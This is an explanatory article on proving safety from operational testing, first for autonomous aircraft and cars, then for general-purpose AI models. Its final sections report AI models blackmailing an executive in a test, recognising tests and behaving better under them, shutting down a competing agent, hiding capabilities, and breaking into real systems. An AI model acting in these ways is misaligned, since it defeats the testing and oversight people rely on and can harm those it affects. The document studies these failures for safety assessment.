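Analysts can use the same method without assuming that perfection is possible. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) considered the 275 million fatality-free miles that a self-driving car would need to show that it was as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. For an airliner, 90% prior confidence that it was 100 times safer than the one-in-a-billion target would reduce the test from 3 billion hours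 to about 750 million, which is still impractical before service.

### Letting each stage limit the next

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turned this reasoning into a plan, which they call *confidence bootstrapping*, for expanding a fleet. The regulator chooses how confident it wants to be that the next stage will pass without an accident. The failure-free hours so far then determine how long that stage can be. For each confidence level, the table gives the required prior probability that there is no dangerous fault.

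| Length of next stage, compared with all hours so far | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times as long | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Suppose the prior is 92% and the regulator wants 95% confidence. In the first year, ten aircraft fly a total of 30,000 hours without a failure. The operator may then fly 150,000 more, which would take the same ten aircraft five years or a fleet of 50 one year. If there are still no failures, the next stage can last 900,000 hours. After five such stages, the fleet would have flown more than 200 million hours.

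Each stage carries up to a 5% risk of an accident, but the total risk over five stages is at most 8%, not 25%, because all of it comes from the 8% chance that the software has a dangerous fault.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted hours faster. If a factory delivers aircraft at a steady rate, and the next stage allows five times the flight hours already flown, one year of safe service supports only about 1.45 more years. After five years of safe service, the fleet could fly for another 7.2 years. That would fall to 5.8 years if the factory then doubled production, and to 4.5 if it quadrupled production. A regulator can therefore control the risk by limiting deliveries.

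A single accident caused by the software invalidates the argument, because it proves that the software has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject the argument after an accident early in service, because an acceptably safe system would be very unlikely to have had one by then.

### The risk on the first flights

Confidence that a safety claim is true leaves some chance that it is false, and that chance dominates the risk at the beginning. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an example in which assessors are 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, it might fail once in 1,000. The probability of an accident on the next use is then at most

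0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Lowering the claim to one in a trillion would hardly change the answer, because almost all the risk comes from the 1% doubt.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, makes the same calculation for a newly certified airliner. If 90% of new types crashed no more than once in 10 million flights but the other 10% crashed once in 100, a passenger on a new type would face about a one in 1,000 risk of a crash on each flight. These figures are invented, and real new airliners have done far better. Strigini proposes adding a backup claim that limits how often the system can fail if the main claim is wrong. In the earlier example, good evidence that even a faulty system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses would cut the initial risk from 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁷.

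Safe service also reduces the risk. After n flights without an accident, the doubt contributes at most about

(1 − p) ÷ p × 0.37 ÷ n

to the risk of the next flight, where p is the initial confidence in the main claim. With p = 99%, this falls to the airlines' present rate, one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, after about 21,000 flights. With p = 90%, it takes about 230,000.

Both numbers are far below the 17 million safe flights needed to show the same rate without any initial confidence. Most of the difference comes from that confidence, so the calculation is only as sound as the reasons for it. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft and its operating conditions stay the same.

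### Software that nobody can presume perfect

A simple monitor might have no dangerous fault, but a vision system trained on thousands of images almost certainly makes some mistakes. Bishop and colleagues accept this objection in their 2022 paper. They think bootstrapping could cover the whole life of a vehicle that does a limited task in a controlled place, such as a truck in a mine, if simple safety monitors protect it. For cars on public roads, which depend heavily on learned components, they support bootstrapping only for early operation.

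For such cars, a very low failure rate replaces "no dangerous fault". In one example, assessors are 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and want 90% confidence that the trial will pass without one. Each stage may then include up to three times as much driving as all previous stages combined. One car drives for the first month, three for the second, and nine for the third. These 13 car-months allow another 39, which would take nine cars a little over four months.

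The approximation holds for roughly the first 100 car-months, or a million kilometres. After that, even the low failure rate begins to affect the result, and more driving cannot remove that effect. If engineers could justify a prior belief only in "no more than one failure in a million hours", the method would never put an aircraft's chance of completing 100,000 hours safely above about 90%, however long its record. They would need further evidence, from simulation or proofs of particular properties, to justify belief in a lower rate.

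Repairs are also less dependable in learned software. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to remove defects might make the failure rate rise and fall without clearly improving.

### Koopman's case against bootstrapping by test miles

In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argues that using early accident-free testing to justify further testing without a driver exposes other road users to undue risk. Koopman makes the same objection to arguments that software is "probably perfect". The objection also applies to manufacturers that release an update to a few vehicles before releasing it to more.

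A short clean record is easy to obtain by luck. An aircraft type that crashes on average once in 10,000 hours has a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 hours without a crash. If the operator treats that record as grounds to fly another 5,000 hours, the chance of a crash during those hours is 39%.

Conservative Bayesian inference allows for this possibility but gives it little weight if the prior is high. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can justify a prior of 90% or more, and whether the public should accept the remaining risk. Koopman's doubts about the prior are hard to answer for software as new as an autonomous airliner's, because no manufacturer has a series of earlier pilotless airliners to cite.

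Koopman's alternative is to bootstrap on the safety case. The developer would need a sound argument for safety before removing the driver, and would then use experience in service to check the argument's assumptions. Suppose a safety case assumes that two sensors disagree once in 10,000 hours, and they disagree three times in the first 1,000. If the assumption were true, the chance of this would be about one in 6,500. The operator could stop flying and investigate, even though no aircraft had crashed. Checking assumptions this way can expose a mistake much sooner than waiting for accidents, but only if the mistake affects something the operator measures.

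### Who bears the early risk

A new technology may save lives overall while endangering people who gain nothing from it. Koopman and Widen argue that it is not enough for an autonomous vehicle to be safer than human drivers on average. They say that, among other things, its developer must avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and the vehicle must not drive in ways that would be negligent for a human driver.

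Koopman (2024) illustrates the problem with two crashes involving Cruise, a driverless taxi company. One involved a fire truck, and in the other a taxi dragged a pedestrian. Both happened at the edge of San Francisco's Tenderloin, a poor district with high drug use. A citywide average could not rule out a higher risk to poorer people, though two crashes are too few to establish one.

Starting with cargo flights raises the same issue. It removes the risk to passengers, who could choose whether to fly, but leaves the risk to people living under the flight path. Routes over empty land would reduce that risk but provide less evidence about busy airports, so a later stage would have to expose more people before engineers knew how the aircraft behaved there.

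### When the software or the route changes

Under a strict reading of the 3/T rule, the count of hours restarts after every update. This wastes evidence if the new version is probably at least as safe as the old one, but counting the old hours in full would ignore the chance that the new version is worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculated in 2020 how much driving a new version of a car needs, depending on how confident an assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no driving of its own. It needs 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% confident, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

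The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the old version needed from the start. The assessor had good independent reasons to believe the old version was safe, but believes the new one is safe only because it is probably no worse. If the developers had equally good direct evidence about the new version, assessing it afresh could require fewer miles.

New surroundings weaken the evidence from earlier operation even if the software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) studied a car moving from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult conditions made up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, so they assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. They wanted to support the claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 scenarios.

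In the driving example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted as only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already completed, the winter evidence raised confidence in the claim from 84% to about 90%. More winter driving would add almost nothing, because the remaining doubt was about whether winter results applied to summer. An airline moving from short flights over land to ocean crossings would find it harder to use its earlier evidence, since it could not easily argue that the new routes were no more dangerous.

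Long records can also mislead if the flights resemble each other. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for doubt about whether successive tests were independent. They found that a growing failure-free record will eventually reduce assessors' confidence in the system unless they start with enough of it. A very long run of successes may suggest that conditions have stayed easy, so it provides little evidence of how the system would perform if they changed.

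### What a missing detail in the records can hide

The value of service experience also depends on what operators record. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad considered a safety monitor that can fail either by intervening when nothing is wrong or by missing a real danger.

The assessors were initially 90% confident that the monitor made at most about one mistake in 9 billion decisions. In one case, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore 95% confidence in the original claim depended on the records and on what the assessors already knew.

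| What the assessors know | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred, but not which kind | roughly 10 billion |
| The kind of failure, and that neither kind can be rarer than a stated minimum | about 10 trillion |
| The kind of failure, but no minimum for each kind separately | no number is enough |

The least detailed record gives the most optimistic answer. A good monitor might almost never raise a false alarm, so a false alarm gives assessors reason to doubt that the monitor is good. Assessors who know only that "a failure" occurred miss this evidence. The calculation is conservative about the prior, but it cannot account for information that it leaves out.

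If each aircraft's monitor made ten independent decisions a second, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would make 10 billion decisions in about five weeks but would take 93 years to make 10 trillion. This assumes that the software does not change. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant updates or changes in operating conditions.

### Hours flown with a safety pilot

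An accident-free flight with a safety pilot shows that the pilot and the automation were safe together. To learn about the automation alone, engineers have to count the times the pilot took over and work out what would have happened if the pilot hadn't.

Suppose an aircraft flies 30,000 hours without an accident, and the safety pilot takes over 60 times. Engineers replay each case in a simulator and find that six would have ended in a crash without the takeover. The automation's own crash rate is about one in 5,000 hours. If the replays leave another four cases in doubt, a cautious analyst would count them as crashes, which makes the rate one in 3,000 hours. Applying the 3/T rule to the accident record alone would have given an upper bound of one in 10,000 hours.

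These replays depend on the simulator. Salako and Muhammad explain that an intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. For an aircraft, the simulator would also have to predict how controllers and other pilots would have responded. Some of a safety pilot's help leaves no trace in the flight controls, such as delaying a departure because of a storm or correcting a misheard instruction.

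Developers sometimes cite a falling number of takeovers as a sign of safety. Zhao and colleagues think this trend is useful for planning but not as a basis for safety claims. The number can fall because the automation improved, because the routes became easier, or because pilots grew to trust the automation and stopped taking over when they should.

### What driverless taxis have shown

Waymo's driverless taxis are the most complete precedent for introducing autonomy in stages. The company tested for years with safety drivers, then removed them in limited areas and expanded city by city. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. By the company's own comparison, they had about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury, and about 80% fewer that caused any injury, than human drivers in the same areas.

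Those differences are too large to be due to chance, because injuries are common enough to count over that distance. The comparison still depends on a fair estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads.

The record is much less informative about deaths. Even if those miles had included no fatal crash, the 3/T rule would support only a rate below one per 42 million miles, while American drivers average one death per 92 million. Waymo has driven more than the 69 million miles in Zhao and colleagues' favourable example, but that example requires strong prior evidence of safety and an unchanging car on unchanging roads. Waymo has updated its software and moved into new cities.

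Driving 127 million miles at 25 miles an hour takes about 5 million hours. An autonomous airliner would need eight times as many hours without a fatal accident to match the airlines' present record, and 600 times as many to support the one-in-a-billion target. Cars also have many minor collisions that reveal problems before anyone dies, whereas airliners have few accidents of any kind, and one crash can kill everyone on board.

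### Where aircraft programmes stand

Aircraft makers are automating parts of a flight, or whole flights in small aircraft. Brazil's regulator has certified Embraer's automatic takeoff system, which controls an airliner as it leaves the runway and begins to climb, while two pilots watch. The approval covers a short, well-defined manoeuvre. It does not show that software could handle the rest of the flight, or an emergency after takeoff, without the pilots.

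Merlin, an American company, is developing automation for existing aircraft, including military transports. Its test flights, which have carried safety pilots, can show that the system flies the aircraft as intended. But without a full account of the pilots' interventions, the flights provide little evidence about flight with no pilot.

Reliable Robotics has gone further in one respect, by flying with nobody on board. In November 2023 it flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft often used for cargo, for about 12 minutes while a remote pilot supervised. The flight showed that the system could taxi, take off and land, but like Autoland's single emergency landing, it is almost no evidence of reliability.

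In 2024 Joby, which makes electric air taxis, bought the autonomy business of Xwing, which developed the runway detector described earlier. Joby plans to start its taxi service with pilots on board, whereas Wisk intends to have none. In 2025 Joby reported more than 40 hours of automated flying around Hawaii in a Caravan, supervised mostly from Guam, over 3,000 miles away. This was a good test of long-distance supervision. But even if nobody had needed to intervene, 40 hours would support only the claim that the system fails less than once every 13 hours. Showing that it matches the airlines' fatal accident record would take a million times as many hours.

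## Applying the same reasoning to tests of general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, answer questions on almost any subject. Many also act as agents that browse the web, edit files or issue refunds. Developers test each model on a sample of tasks, then release it to users whose requests will go far beyond that sample. Because this resembles the airliner's problem, researchers have borrowed aviation's methods. The arithmetic applies directly, but AI has no agreed equivalent of the one-in-a-billion target, and some users deliberately look for failures.

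### What 10,000 harmless answers prove

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from real use and finds no harmful answer. By the 3/T rule, with prompts in place of hours, the rate of harmful answers is below

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003 per prompt,

with 95% confidence. If people send the model a billion prompts a day, that limit still allows up to

10⁹ × 0.0003 = 300,000 harmful answers a day.

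The true number might be far lower, but this test cannot show it. To support a limit of one harmful answer a day, the developer would need 3 billion harmless answers in a row. A service of that size produces 3 billion answers in three days, but someone has to judge them. At a minute each, this would take 25,000 people a full year. Developers therefore often use another AI model as the test oracle. If that model catches only 80% of harmful answers, the limit from the original test rises to 375,000 a day.

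Aviation's severity grades are useful here, because 300,000 rude answers a day would matter much less than 300,000 sets of working instructions for making poison gas. If we again count prompts instead of hours, the test result would meet aviation's limit for a minor failure condition but miss the limit for a major one by a factor of 30. A random sample may also not include the most dangerous requests. If one prompt in 100,000 asks about chemical weapons, a sample of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including one.

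### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer 999 times may get a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to learn more from each test prompt by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is still 63%.

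Their method extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in a small test to the most dangerous in a larger set. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. For prompts ten times rarer, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes this pattern continues, so the exponent falls to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although the test may have produced none. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest results.

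The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using four versions of Anthropic's Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. For misuse, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000.

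That accuracy is good enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely soon after release, but it is much weaker support for a claim that failures will be extremely rare. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, whereas going from 10,000 test prompts to a billion a day is a 100,000-fold increase. The trend might change beyond the data, as it might when extrapolating from near misses to collisions. The method also assumes that prompts in service resemble those in the test.

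### Certifying a model against a stated failure rate

Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether a model was safe enough, because nobody has agreed on an acceptable failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and a Council of Europe treaty all call for risk management without specifying such a rate. It proposes a two-stage procedure modelled on aviation. First, a public authority sets a maximum failure probability and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer then tests a sample and must show that an upper limit on the failure rate does not exceed that maximum.

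The second stage uses a tool called RoMA. It makes many slightly altered copies of one input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

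RoMA's estimates for small ACAS Xu networks were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. The formal guarantee often did not hold for language models, because their scores often did not follow a bell curve when researchers added typing errors to sentences. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% in one case where the exact figure was 94.61%, but that difference of 0.0017 is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

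This matters because Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with a car's emergency-braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They describe the steps but report no measured failure rate. The formula they use for the sampling margin, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how far out of reach the target is. Even if the limit applied to each image instead of each hour, a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence would require

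4.6 ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) = 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

Failure-free testing would need 4.6 billion, which is already impractical for most systems.

Levy and Perl cite aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit as evidence that numerical limits can be verified for highly complex systems. For software, though, aviation regulators accept design assurance instead of verifying that number. The first stage of their proposal is more useful, since it would require someone to publicly set an acceptable failure rate before the developer sees the test results.

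### Measuring how reliably agents work

An agent's average score can hide the differences that matter most to its operator. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) derives 12 measures of reliability, in four groups, from a review of practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service, in this case for an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

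| Group | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Does it cope with faults, new formats and rephrased instructions? | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many did worse when instructions were rephrased |
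| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will succeed? | Recent models' confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity |

To measure consistency, the researchers score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of attempts. One always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, so it scores 1. The other succeeds four times out of five on every task and scores 0.36. An operator could use the first agent safely by keeping it to the 80 tasks, which amounts to stating its operating domain. Restricting the second agent to certain tasks would not help, because it is equally likely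 to fail on all of them.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The tests used one agent design per benchmark, so a different design might do better. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Leaving out the faulty tasks made the agents look noticeably better at judging their own success, because a wrong answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident.

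They keep safety out of the overall score so that good average performance cannot hide a rare disaster. But they weight a high-severity violation only four times as heavily as a low-severity one, whereas aviation allows a catastrophic failure condition a million times less often than a minor one. The sample is also far too small to measure rare disasters. If an agent completed all 26 tasks without a serious violation, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only serious-violation rates above about 11%. Repeating the same tasks five times would not help much, because the repeats are not independent.

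### Instructions with no expiry date

Aviation software also needs written requirements, and its approval depends on the conditions it was assessed for. Zietsman (2026) argues in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that the written instructions for AI agents should meet similar standards, even though nobody can trace a model's behaviour to requirements as engineers trace ordinary code. The instructions should specify what counts as success, how it will be checked, and when the instructions need review. The last idea comes from DO-330, aviation's guidance on software tools, which requires the applicant to show that a tool's approval still holds if the tool's operating environment changes.

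Zietsman scored 34 documents that govern AI systems against seven principles. Thirty-two (94%) scored below half marks. Under an earlier version of the scoring method, which had five principles, 37% scored below half marks. Much of the increase comes from adding a principle about expiry. No document stated when it would expire, so all of them scored zero on that principle. Zietsman designed the scoring method and admits that using it to find a gap is circular. There is no evidence yet that agents with higher-scoring instructions fail less often.

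The finding about expiry is more convincing, because it is easy to check whether a document contains a review date or a condition that triggers a review. The finding matters because developers update models often, and each update can make earlier test results less relevant. Levy and Perl would require recertification after every material update. Automated tests make this feasible, but the developer would have to collect the whole sample again.

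### Users who search for failures and models that recognise tests

Unlike the weather an aircraft meets, some of a model's inputs are chosen to expose its weak points. Suppose that one wording in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions. Random testing would probably miss it, and ordinary users would seldom type it. Once someone finds it and posts it online, thousands of people may use it the next day. The fault itself has then changed the operational profile, so the failure rate measured before release no longer applies. Levy and Perl's certificate and Rabanser and colleagues' measures both exclude deliberate attacks.

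Users can also reach a harmful answer gradually. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the AI developer advises testing long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. The natural trial is therefore a whole conversation, just as it is a whole flight for an airliner. The oracle, which decides whether a response passes, also needs careful design. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well on a test that counted refusals, but it would not help a person in crisis.

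A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in service. In an experiment set in fictional companies, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Several later models never did so in the same test, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), but Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results.

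More tests of the same kind cannot resolve that doubt, because a safe model and an unsafe one that recognises every test would both pass. If a regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe in this way, that probability will still be at least 10% after a million passes. The regulator would need different evidence, such as records of real use or tests that the model cannot tell from real use.

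### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers nevertheless have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case. The part on misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, argues among other things that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In one test, its Claude Mythos 5 model shut down a competing agent.

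The claim about unnoticed misalignment draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training process itself, and tests of the current models. Several kinds of evidence are better than one, but they can share a weakness. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time. If they were independent, both would miss it 1% of the time. If there were also a 5% chance that the model could recognise and pass both, they would both miss it about 6% of the time. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised the same concern about an earlier Anthropic report in March.

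Three METR researchers assessed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

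If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, its intentions matter less, just as a fault in a small drone matters less than the same fault in an airliner. But this argument has to be made again for each more capable model, and it depends on tests that measure capability correctly. A model that hid its abilities during those tests could invalidate the argument.

Both fields use independent assessment, but METR has less power than an aviation regulator. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, though it did not and removed nothing from it. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

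Outside scrutiny can still uncover gaps in a developer's evidence. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company found a fourth incident in a set that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious. An automatic filter reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, so the result depends on neither the filter nor Claude having missed a serious incident.

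METR had much more access when it assessed another part of the August report, on the risk that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also says those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical of the corresponding argument in February's report, saying that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.
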